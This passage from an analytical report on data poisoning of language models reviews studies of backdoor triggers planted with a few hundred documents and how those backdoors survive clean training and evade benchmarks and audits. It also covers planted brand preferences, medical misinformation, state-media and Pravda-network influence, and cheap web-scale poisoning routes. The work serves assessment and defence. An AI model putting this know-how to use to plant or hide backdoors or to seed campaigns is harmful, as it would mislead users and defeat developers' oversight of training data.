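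The researchers measured the rise in perplexity by having each model continue 300 unseen text excerpts with and without the trigger. They set the threshold for success at a rise of 50, based on their judgement of when text becomes noticeably degraded. The exact threshold hardly matters, because with 250 or 500 poisoned documents every model ended with a rise of more than 200.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. Anthropic's account of the study describes how the 250-document runs developed. I calculated the middle two shares myself.

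| Model size | Poison share of tokens | Point in training where perplexity began to rise | Rise late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 0.0035% | about 75% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 0.0011% | about 45% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 0.0003% | 55 to 60% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 0.00016% | 55 to 60% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model had by far the largest share of poisoned documents, but it learned the backdoor last and most weakly. With 500 poisoned documents, the four curves nearly coincided.

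The best way to test whether the count or the share matters is to compare models of the same size. In the 600-million-parameter model, 100 poisoned documents in 6 billion tokens failed at a share of 0.0028%, while 250 in 24 billion tokens worked at a share of only 0.0018%. The same reversal occurs in the 2-billion-parameter model, where poisoning failed at 0.0008% and worked at 0.0005% (own calculations). Any threshold between 100 and 250 documents separates all these successes from the failures, but no threshold on the share does.

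That doesn't quite show that clean data has no effect. In the main runs, the model grew along with the corpus, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset some dilution. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that model size may help the attack. At a fixed model size, the amount of clean text varied only fourfold. The poisoned documents also had similar lengths throughout, so the results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens matters.

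### What 100 documents lacked

The local share is 100% with both 100 and 500 poisoned documents, so it can't explain why 100 failed. The model also needs enough examples to learn the pattern, and how many it needs depends on the model and the behaviour rather than on the corpus.

The training curves indicate roughly where this number lies. In the runs with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity began to climb after the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models had seen about 100 to 125 of them, the 2-billion model about 100 to 200, and the smallest model about 150 to 250. So the 100-document runs ended at or just before the point where perplexity began to climb in the other runs. Nobody has tested 150 documents, which might have been enough for the larger models.

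### Poisoned samples and training steps

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied the details on Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and implanted the English-to-German backdoor.

The researchers varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% in runs of 300 training steps. The success rates for all these mixtures fell on nearly the same curve when plotted against the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on. This is cleaner evidence than the scaling runs provide, because the model stayed the same while the share varied fiftyfold. But 300 steps is a tiny part of the 143,000-step pretraining run.

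They also tested whether earlier clean training protects a model. They started from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps and, with the same learning rate, trained on batches of only poisoned documents. The attack had a high success rate after four such batches at every checkpoint, so a model with four times as much clean training was no harder to poison.

Each poisoned sample was less effective when poison made up more of the batch. A training step averages the adjustments from all the samples in its batch, which holds 1,024 for Pythia. So 512 poisoned samples contribute to only one step if they make up half the batch, but to five steps if they make up a tenth of each batch (own calculation). Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, so extra samples in the same step are partly wasted.

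If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents works as a measure because those documents are so sparse. If the 13-billion-parameter model used batches of Pythia's size, about 2.1 million tokens, its 250 poisoned documents would be scattered over roughly 124,000 batches (own calculation). Hardly any two would share a batch, so nearly every document would fall in a separate training step.

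The number of training steps that contain poison can't be the whole explanation, though. Four were enough when every document in the batch was poisoned, but 100 scattered documents, which would have produced about 100 such steps, were too few in the main experiment. The two experiments tested different behaviours, but the strength of each step probably matters as well as the number of steps.

### What happens after the poison stops

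After Souly and colleagues stopped adding poison, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the German backdoor slowly faded. Backdoors that had all reached a success rate near 100% with different data mixtures faded at different speeds, and one that weakened faster than another at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

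Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. With further clean training, this fault disappeared much faster than the backdoor did. An auditor who tries approximate triggers is therefore less likely to find poison from early in a training run. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor either, as none of eight benchmark scores changed by more than one percentage point.

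Training aimed at the planted behaviour weakened the backdoor more than training on ordinary clean text did. Souly and colleagues simulated alignment training with examples of German questions answered in English, which brought the backdoor's success rate in the poisoned Pythia model close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model with a similar backdoor, 100 examples brought the rate below 30%. In both cases they knew which behaviour to correct, but a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not.

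### Count and share in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments cover a much wider range of clean data amounts for a fixed model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant to comply with harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. Raising the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching backdoor passed an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The poisoned share at that threshold therefore fell from 5–9% in the smallest dataset to 0.05–0.09% in the largest (own calculation).

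They also searched for a formula that would fit these results. With $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, it was

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}.$$

Solving for the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate $r$ gives

$$k \approx \frac{\ln\left[\ln(n/2)\,/\,\ln(1/r)\right]}{\ln(1/0.9)},$$

which grows like the logarithm of a logarithm of $n$. For 80% success, a hundredfold increase from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises $k$ only from about 32 to about 37 (own calculation). Both values are below the 50 to 90 observed, so the formula is more useful for its shape than for its predictions. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation. For the Pythia experiments, the fitted formula didn't include the size of the dataset at all.

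In the Llama experiment, for every poisoned example, the dataset also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. When Souly and colleagues added clean data, they added harmless instructions and kept the number of these refusals fixed. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated clean data makes little difference, but it did not test the effect of adding more examples that directly contrast with the poisoned ones.

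The training recipe mattered more than the amount of clean data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. For Llama, the order of the data mattered. Poison concentrated at the beginning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed erased its effect. Poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 examples and the learning rate stayed constant. In that arrangement, clean data did help protect the model, which needed more poison after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

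Earlier studies of fine-tuning mostly reported the share of poisoned data. One attack on preference training failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. Souly and colleagues point out that none of these studies varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so their thresholds may have been counts rather than shares. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the count and the share separately in 161 fine-tuning runs, and also found that the count determined whether the backdoor was installed.

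### Harder rules need more examples

A backdoor that responds to one fixed phrase is about as simple as a backdoor can be. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied how the amount of poison required changes with the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. In one experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of $k$ chosen strings, with $k$ running from 1 to 10. Kaneko fine-tuned language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on between 30 and 10,000 examples and found that the smallest dataset that brought the error below 5% grew with $k$.

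Kaneko's task was also harder than Souly and colleagues' because the training data included near misses, which contained some but not all of the strings. The model therefore had to learn when to do nothing.

Another experiment used lists of 16 numbers to compare an easy rule with one that is practically impossible to learn. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. Under the hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, similar to constructions used in cryptography. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Accuracy is the average of the scores on triggers and non-triggers, so guessing scores 50%.

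| Triggers in the training data | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 58% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 51% |

Under the hard rule, the model memorized many of its training examples, reaching 85% accuracy on them, but learned nothing that applied to new inputs. Kaneko mixed the number lists with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of 1 to 9. If that ratio was the same for every row, the poisoned share stayed constant while accuracy on the easy rule rose from chance to 91%.

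Kaneko also proves a simple result that explains the pattern. If the attacker's rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, then a training procedure that installs the backdoor has learned the rule, since the finished model can be used to tell triggers from other inputs. An attacker therefore can't succeed with fewer examples than an efficient learner would need for the same rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure to reconstruct the rule, but those examples are difficult to get.

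The figure of 250 poisoned documents is roughly the number of examples that one pretraining procedure needed to learn one easy rule. A trigger that depends on several conditions could need thousands, so an assessor can't assume that 250 applies to every attack.

### When clean data helps the poison

Neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents accounts for what the clean data contains. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean examples made a fixed amount of poison more effective. They instructed a language model to answer everything in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but a model fine-tuned on output from an earlier version of itself can still pick up traits such as answering in German, an effect called subliminal learning. Every poisoned prompt included the name Michael as the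 trigger.

A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for other names or for no name, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps still gave 0%, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones gave at most 4%.

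Their explanation is that poison on its own doesn't show the model what the German goes with. Every poisoned example contains both the name and the number task, and the task is the more prominent feature, so training attributes the trait to the task. Clean lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. They describe this with a small regression model in which the strength of the backdoor is

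$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 when combined with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. More clean data can't raise the strength above 0.77 (own calculations), a limit that depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

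Unrelated clean data had no such effect. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the rate of German answers was zero. A second experiment showed that the effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. A model trained on outdated bird names took on a 19th-century persona in 8% of its answers to the trigger. The rate rose to 72% when Clarke and colleagues added modern bird names to the training data.

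Poisoning still required a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 gave a peak rate of about 21%, and 1,500 gave 78%. Near this minimum, adding clean data weakened the effect. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs peaked at 10% and 24% among 25,000 clean lists, but at 0% and 2% among 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rate stayed high even among 400,000 clean ones.

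Clarke and colleagues connect the minimum to the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists, the model learned nothing in batches of 64 or fewer, while two of three runs with batches of 256 peaked at 24%. This fits poorly with the simplest form of the gradient-step hypothesis. In each pass over the data, batches of 16 would give about 480 poisoned steps, compared with about 280 for batches of 256 (own calculation), yet only the larger batches worked. Perhaps a faint signal fades over the many clean steps in between. The poisoned steps in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs were surely much further apart, but gibberish after a trigger is a far stronger signal than a hint of German in a list of numbers.

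This effect probably matters little in pretraining, because a web corpus already contains plenty of clean text without the trigger. It matters more for fine-tuning and for audits. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the dataset with clean examples of the same task.

### How far the constant count has been tested

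*TARE* (2026), a study of methods for removing backdoors, includes a partial replication with three runs for each dose on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. With 250 documents the attack succeeded every time, and larger doses added nothing. With 50 documents it already succeeded on 60% to 79% of prompts, so the threshold was lower than in the gibberish experiment. The replication used a single model size, so it confirms that 250 documents can be enough but not that the number needed stays constant as models and corpora grow.

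*Gaperon* (2025) tested poisoning beyond 13 billion parameters by planting language-switching triggers in the pretraining data of English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The two larger models switched language more than 98% of the time. But each trigger used 25,600 poisoned samples, about 100 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. The result shows that a 24-billion-parameter model can learn such a trigger, but it provides little evidence about the minimum number of poisoned samples required.

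Published criticism has mostly concerned what people infer from the 250 documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data, and that a 13-billion-parameter model is far smaller than a frontier model. Anthropic lists the same two gaps as open questions. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* provides some evidence on harder behaviours. Its planted agent command became less reliable at lower poison rates, but in a corpus of fixed size a lower rate also means fewer poisoned documents.

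The narrow range of data is a serious limitation. The largest corpus in the main runs is only about 20 times the size of the smallest, and JoyAI-LLM Flash trained on 80 times as much text as that largest corpus. Souly and colleagues also trained their models on between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 1,900 for the smaller LLaMA-3. If larger model size offset the dilution of poisoned documents in the experiment, a small model trained on a huge corpus would lack that offset.

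Forgetting might also break the pattern. With Pythia-sized batches, 250 poisoned documents arrive about 23 steps apart in the 600-million-parameter model's corpus and 500 steps apart in the 13-billion-parameter model's. In a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, they would be nearly 40,000 steps apart (own calculations). The German backdoor lost strength over a few thousand clean steps, so a model could plausibly forget much of one poisoned document before it reached the next. The attack showed no visible loss when the gap grew from 23 to 500 steps, but nobody has published a test of a gap near 40,000.

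### Choosing between count and share

The threshold and the local share can be combined into a rough rule. Let $m$ be the number of examples a model needs to learn the planted behaviour, and let $H$ be the number of honest documents that contain the same context. If the behaviour becomes harmful at a local share $s$, the attacker needs about

$$k \ge \max\left(m,\ \frac{s}{1-s}\,H\right)$$

planted documents. When $H$ is much smaller than $m$, the count is what matters and the size of the corpus drops out. When $H$ is much larger, the attacker has to keep up with honest writers, and the required number grows with the corpus. The table applies the rule with $m = 250$ and $s = 50\%$ to the corpus of 155 million documents and to one ten times larger (own calculation).

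| How often clean documents contain the context | Planted documents needed | Needed in a corpus ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 155,000 | 1.55 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,550 | 15,500 |
| 1 in a million | 250 | 1,550 |
| 1 in 10 million | 250 | 250 |
| Never | 250 | 250 |

No experiment has tested this rule where $m$ and $H$ are close, and real models may need more examples when honest text contradicts the poison.

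For average performance, the relevant context is all text, so $H$ is the whole corpus and an assessor should use the share of poisoned documents, as Halder and colleagues do. For a claim about a well-known company, the assessor should use the poisoned share of documents about that company. For a trigger phrase that nobody else writes, the assessor should use the count, planning on a few hundred documents for a simple behaviour and more for a complicated rule. Searching the corpus for the context gives a good estimate of $H$, but finding $m$ requires a training experiment.

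## Judge campaigns about subjects that honest text also covers

Journalists, pilots and hobbyists also write about the planes of an aircraft maker that a campaign praises. The bound on average harm is little help for such a small subject, and trigger experiments may underestimate how many planted documents a campaign needs, because honest text competes with the planted text. The local share, meaning the planted fraction of text on the subject, should be a better guide. The most direct test so far is the brand-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues.

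### A planted preference between two companies

Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from the Olmo 3 data pool. They used about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio. They mixed in short questions and answers that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They wrote 60 items for each pair, with varying reasons such as safety or cost. They put 40 in the training data, at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens, and kept the other 20 for testing.

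To score a model, the researchers gave it held-out questions. For each question, they compared the probability of an answer that favoured the attacker's company with that of the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 100% means the answer favouring the attacker's company was always more probable, and a model with no bias scores about 50%. Models trained without poison scored between 52% and 55%. The table gives the rise over the clean model of the same size, in percentage points, with the number of poison tokens in brackets (own calculation).

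| Model size | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 (26,000) | +9.5 (260,000) | +18.6 (2.6 million) |
| 150 million | +4.7 (60,000) | +16.0 (600,000) | +20.1 (6 million) |
| 260 million | +6.5 (104,000) | +15.1 (1 million) | +19.6 (10 million) |
| 709 million | +11.1 (284,000) | +17.6 (2.8 million) | +20.7 (28 million) |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 (520,000) | +18.7 (5.2 million) | +19.0 (52 million) |

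Each column has a fixed poison share, so the shift would be constant within a column if only the share mattered. It is nearly constant in the last column, but in the first it almost quadruples as the number of poison tokens grows twentyfold. Comparing runs with similar counts and different shares is more informative, and it favours the count as the explanation (own reanalysis). The 65-million-parameter model with 260,000 poison tokens shifted by 9.5 points, and the 709-million-parameter model with 284,000 shifted by 11.1, although its poison share was ten times lower.

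Another comparison gives the count less support. About 600,000 tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the largest model by only 11.2. In two more pairs of runs with similar counts, the results differ by less than 1.5 points, but they are so close to the apparent ceiling of about 20 points that neither the count nor the share could make much difference. Overall, the table supports the count more than the share, but not conclusively.

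Model size is also a confounder. In each of these comparisons, the model with the lower share is about nine to eleven times larger. If larger models learn more from each planted token, that could hide the effect of dilution. Within a single model size, the count and the share rise together, so the table can't separate them. One could separate them by training one model size on corpora of very different lengths, as Souly and colleagues did over a fourfold range for the gibberish backdoor.

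The local share also doesn't easily explain the first column. When the corpus grows and the poison share stays fixed, honest text about Boeing should grow in step with the planted text, so the local share stays the same and an ideal model would shift by the same amount at every size. The smallest models may have had too few examples to learn the preference. At about 50 tokens per item, 26,000 tokens are roughly 500 items, or each of the 40 texts repeated about 13 times (own calculation).

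A second explanation is that less honest text competes with the campaign than it seems. Many people write about Boeing, but far fewer compare the two makers and say flatly that one is better. Among documents that do, the planted text may already be in the majority at a share of 0.01%. This would explain why ten times more poison moved the largest model only from +18.7 to +19.0. An assessor should therefore count the honest documents that answer the same question as the campaign, because counting every page that mentions the company could make the campaign look far weaker than it is.

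The effect didn't depend on an obvious format. Graf and colleagues first wrote the items as dialogues between a user and an assistant, then tried plain question-and-answer labels and no labels. At a share of 0.1%, the unlabeled versions still shifted the base models by 17 to 20 points. But the test questions closely resembled the planted ones, and a change in relative probability may not change what a model writes when someone asks for advice. The smallest shifts are also less certain because each score averages only 60 held-out questions. Fine-tuning removed much of the preference, especially in the larger models.

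### False medical claims

Medical claims, unlike a preference for Citroen over Renault, can be wrong and dangerous. In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used training dataset that includes medical literature. In their main example, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles written by a language model and raised harmful content in the poisoned model's output by 4.8%.

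TechSpot also reports that, at the same poison share, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. Some of those errors are not due to the poison, because a clean model also gets medical questions wrong. If the 4.8% is a relative increase and both figures describe the same answers, the clean model was already wrong about 6.7% of the time and the poison added about 0.3 percentage points (own calculation). If it is an increase in percentage points, the poison caused most of the errors.

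NYU Langone, the health system where part of the team works, reports that standard medical benchmarks didn't reveal the poisoned models. Such benchmarks mostly test textbook knowledge, so a model can keep its score while becoming less reliable on one subject. The team then checked the models' output against a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content. A defender would also need to know how many correct answers such a check wrongly flags.

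The poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the attack hadn't targeted. The local-share calculation doesn't predict this because it treats each context separately. Perhaps the false articles taught the models a careless style of medical writing as well as particular claims. If so, counting only the pages about vaccines would miss some of the harm.

For a model the size of LLaMA 2, which trained on two trillion tokens, the researchers estimated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles. They kept the poisoned share at 0.001% and scaled up from 2,000 articles because the corpus is 20 times larger. That is reasonable if honest writing about vaccines grows with the corpus and competes with the false claims. If the false claims are about details that honest authors rarely discuss, 2,000 articles might still be enough.

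### Why agreement among errors matters

It would be reassuring if models had some tendency to prefer true statements over false ones that appear equally often. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of $c$, and gives the $k$ wrong answers that the error generator could produce probabilities of $w_1,\dots,w_k$, its score is the correct answer's share of the total:

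$$s = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + \cdots + w_k}.$$

A model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, so it somewhat favoured the truth. Smaller models showed no such preference. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8%, falling below 50% mostly because the wrong answers were slightly shorter. With models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changed how they were picked for the training data. The correct answer's share fell from 55% to 43% when the model could learn to predict which wrong answer would appear.

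In one exception, a consistent rule changed only the first multiplication in a calculation, and the model still assigned 55.6% of the probability to the correct answer. Mathematics is also an unusual subject, and a false claim about a vaccine may conflict with much more of what a model has learned elsewhere. Models may therefore sometimes resist a consistent falsehood, but a developer shouldn't rely on training to filter one out.

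Scattered errors are also weak because they split among many wrong answers. Suppose that half of all pages give the right answer to a question and the other half divide evenly among 12 wrong ones. Each wrong answer then appears on about 4% of the pages, and a model that picks the most likely answer is right every time. If the same number of wrong pages all agree, their answer ties with the right one (own calculation). On a subject with plenty of honest text, coordination mainly adds this agreement.

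### State media as a natural experiment

Governments that control their press have published coordinated text for decades, mostly to influence people. That text can count as coordinated poisoning even if nobody wrote it with language models in mind. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, in the multilingual training corpus CulturaX matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate was as high as 24%, so the 1.64% figure understates the state's presence on those subjects by a factor of up to 15 (own calculation).

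Waight and colleagues then further trained Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on such text. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where no change would give 50%. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. The model had no access to web search, so the effect came from training. But this text came at the end of training, with no later clean text to weaken its influence, so 6,400 documents scattered through pretraining might do less.

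The evidence on commercial models is more indirect. Nine annotators compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Messing, a co-author, replicated these patterns with newer models in 2026. These correlations could partly reflect what ordinary people in those countries write, or don't dare to write.

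A campaign can also gain a larger share of a corpus without publishing anything new. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) traced state-funded and public media through FineWeb, a large cleaned web corpus, in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. In its English text, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise since 2024 mostly to independent broadcasters blocking crawlers.

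State media's share of all English pages also fell over the same period, from 0.36% to 0.19%. So controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% of the corpus to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to about 0.013% (own calculation). The outlet classification dates from 2025 and counts some broadcasters as controlled that earlier versions didn't. With the 2022 classification, the controlled share of state media pages rises from 33% to 82%, which is nearly as steep.

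Languages with little text online are more exposed to campaigns. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets. An assessor who measures a campaign only against the English web would miss this exposure. Graf and colleagues also expect that an attacker could saturate a smaller language more easily.

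### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, is the best-known campaign that may have targeted language models directly. It republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing itself, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It targets 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an audit by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, archived by the AI Incident Database. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in early 2025 that the network seemed to be publishing for chatbots rather than for people, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming".

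If all 3.6 million articles were added to the 252.6 billion web documents that Olmo 3's developers started with, they would make up about 0.0014% of the total (own calculation). That share would not noticeably affect a model's average performance. But if hardly anyone else mentions a claim, a few hundred articles could make up most of the training text about it.

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network and reported that 33% of answers repeated the claims. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticise the audit for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to call it disinformation. In April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5%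 supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers, about 1%, used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute these cases to "data voids", subjects on which searches find little reliable information. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 came from NewsGuard's questions and the other 20 from questions matched to very specific stories on those sites, so none came from questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers argue that if grooming worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

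This last step doesn't follow. A data void is a context in which a large share of the text is unreliable, and successful poisoning would also be most visible there, since honest text outweighs it elsewhere. The same pattern is therefore evidence of a gap in honest coverage, but also compatible with a campaign that fills the gap. Lawfare describes campaigns that spread a story across many fringe sites until searches for its particular wording find little else. Alyukov and colleagues allow that a campaign could target gaps, but point out that the Pravda sites translate everything they can find, including stories that mainstream media cover. That is a fair argument about the network's intentions, but judging harm depends more on how the chatbots would have answered if the pages hadn't existed.

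Invented events are a particularly difficult kind of gap in coverage. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for disinformation risk, gives an example in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Russian state media reported the capture of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye, and GDI found no mainstream coverage because the capture hadn't happened. Since reporters seldom write about things that didn't happen, a false event can have almost as little competing text as a trigger phrase, even when the wider subject, such as the war in Ukraine, is heavily covered.

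GDI asked two models with live web search, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, about claims it chose because they lacked mainstream coverage. Each model repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers, counting those that attributed it to Russia or cast doubt on it. Mistral presented the claim as true in about 34% of all its answers and Claude in about 20% (own calculation). These rates are much higher than the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, mainly because GDI asked only about claims without mainstream coverage. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users see false claims. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers to the Volnoye question ranged from a flat yes to finding no evidence, so asking a question once is a weak test.

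A much larger study complicates the information-gap explanation. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. About 35% of the answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with about 10% in English and 4% in Latvian. The assistants cited such sources most often on well-documented topics, where there was no information gap to fill. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, and nearly all the rest came from openly state-run media and institutions. The answers were generally factual, so the citation rates don't measure false belief.

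### Training effects and search effects

Most of the evidence on the Pravda network concerns live search, where a chatbot finds pages after the user asks a question. None of the three audits shows that the network's articles changed what a model learned in training. GDI's Volnoye example dates from July 2026, so the models almost certainly found it through live search. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues blame the way assistants select sources, and they found no increase in exposure as the election approached.

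The distinction affects how much text an attacker needs. A search tool typically gives the model a few pages, so one planted page can be a large part of what it reads, however large the web is. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave models access to different countries' state media and asked about territorial disputes. Without any retraining, the answers shifted towards the claims of whichever country's media the model retrieved, and the effect was strongest for English-language media aimed at foreigners. By contrast, a trained preference remains when search is off, and a developer can't remove it by deleting a page.

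The obvious way to tell whether a false claim came from search or training is to ask the same questions with search switched off. A missing citation doesn't rule out search, because GDI found that Claude sometimes searched without giving links. If the claim persists without search and predates the model's training data, training is a plausible cause, although the model may be guessing. Comparing two models that differ only in whether their training data included the campaign would give better evidence, but few organisations can afford to train both.

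Blocking sites also provides only limited evidence. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers drawing on them fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number agreeing with the false claims didn't clearly change, at 10 and 13 in the two conditions. The sample is small, and other sites may well have carried the same stories.

### Dissent, mistakes and campaigns in the same data

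Suppose 10% of the pages about a medicine report that it causes headaches. A few doctors may have noticed a real side effect that most of their colleagues missed, the pages may all repeat an error from one old leaflet, or a competitor may have paid for them. If the wording is the same in all three cases, the training loss and the trained model are also the same, and no statistical method can distinguish the cases from the text alone.

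Repetition isn't proof of a coordinated campaign, since hundreds of newspapers print the same news agency report. Disagreement with the majority isn't a sign of poisoning either. In the early 1980s, a filter that kept only the consensus view on stomach ulcers would have removed the papers that correctly blamed bacteria.

Coordination can produce the majority view on a subject. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, makes this argument about Russian-language text on politically sensitive topics, where the law suppresses other views. The model's developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. Methods that trust the majority of sources would instead keep the majority view and treat the remaining dissent as outliers.

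Domain blocklists are easy to apply, but they miss a lot of propaganda. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the supporting pages, because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model did better, with an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines the fraction of supporting pages the model found with the fraction of flagged pages that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. Smaller models often flagged a page as propaganda merely because it discussed the same topic.

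That last kind of error can make a training corpus worse. Suppose a corpus has 100 pages about a false claim, of which 30 support it and 70 rebut it. A careless filter removes 20 of the supporting pages and 60 of the rebuttals. That leaves 10 of each, so the supporting share rises from 30% to 50%. A developer who filters by topic should therefore check how many rebuttals the filter removed, as well as how much propaganda.

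Better evidence of coordination usually comes from outside the text, such as shared ownership of sites, accounts that post the same message within minutes of each other, or payments to authors. Converting a page to plain text removes much of this evidence, so an assessor who suspects a campaign needs the original pages and their crawl dates.

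## Estimate how much planted text enters a corpus and survives post-training

A false claim published on the web affects the final model only if a crawler saves the page after the claim appears, the developer's software keeps the text, and the text's effect outlasts post-training. Researchers have measured most of these steps, but never all of them for the same campaign.

Early measurements covered sources that an attacker could identify in advance. Some image datasets contain only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that many of the domains hosting the images had expired. For about $60 a year, someone could have bought enough domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset the researchers priced. In a simulation on a private copy of a dataset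 of about 400 million images, replacing 1,000 of them (0.00025%) changed a model's label for a chosen image 60% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues also estimated that someone who edited Wikipedia shortly before one of its regular snapshots could have altered 6.5% of the English articles in that snapshot, even if editors soon reversed the changes. They did not poison any data themselves and found no sign that anyone had used the expired domains to poison a dataset. Six of the image datasets have since added checksums that reveal when an image has been replaced.

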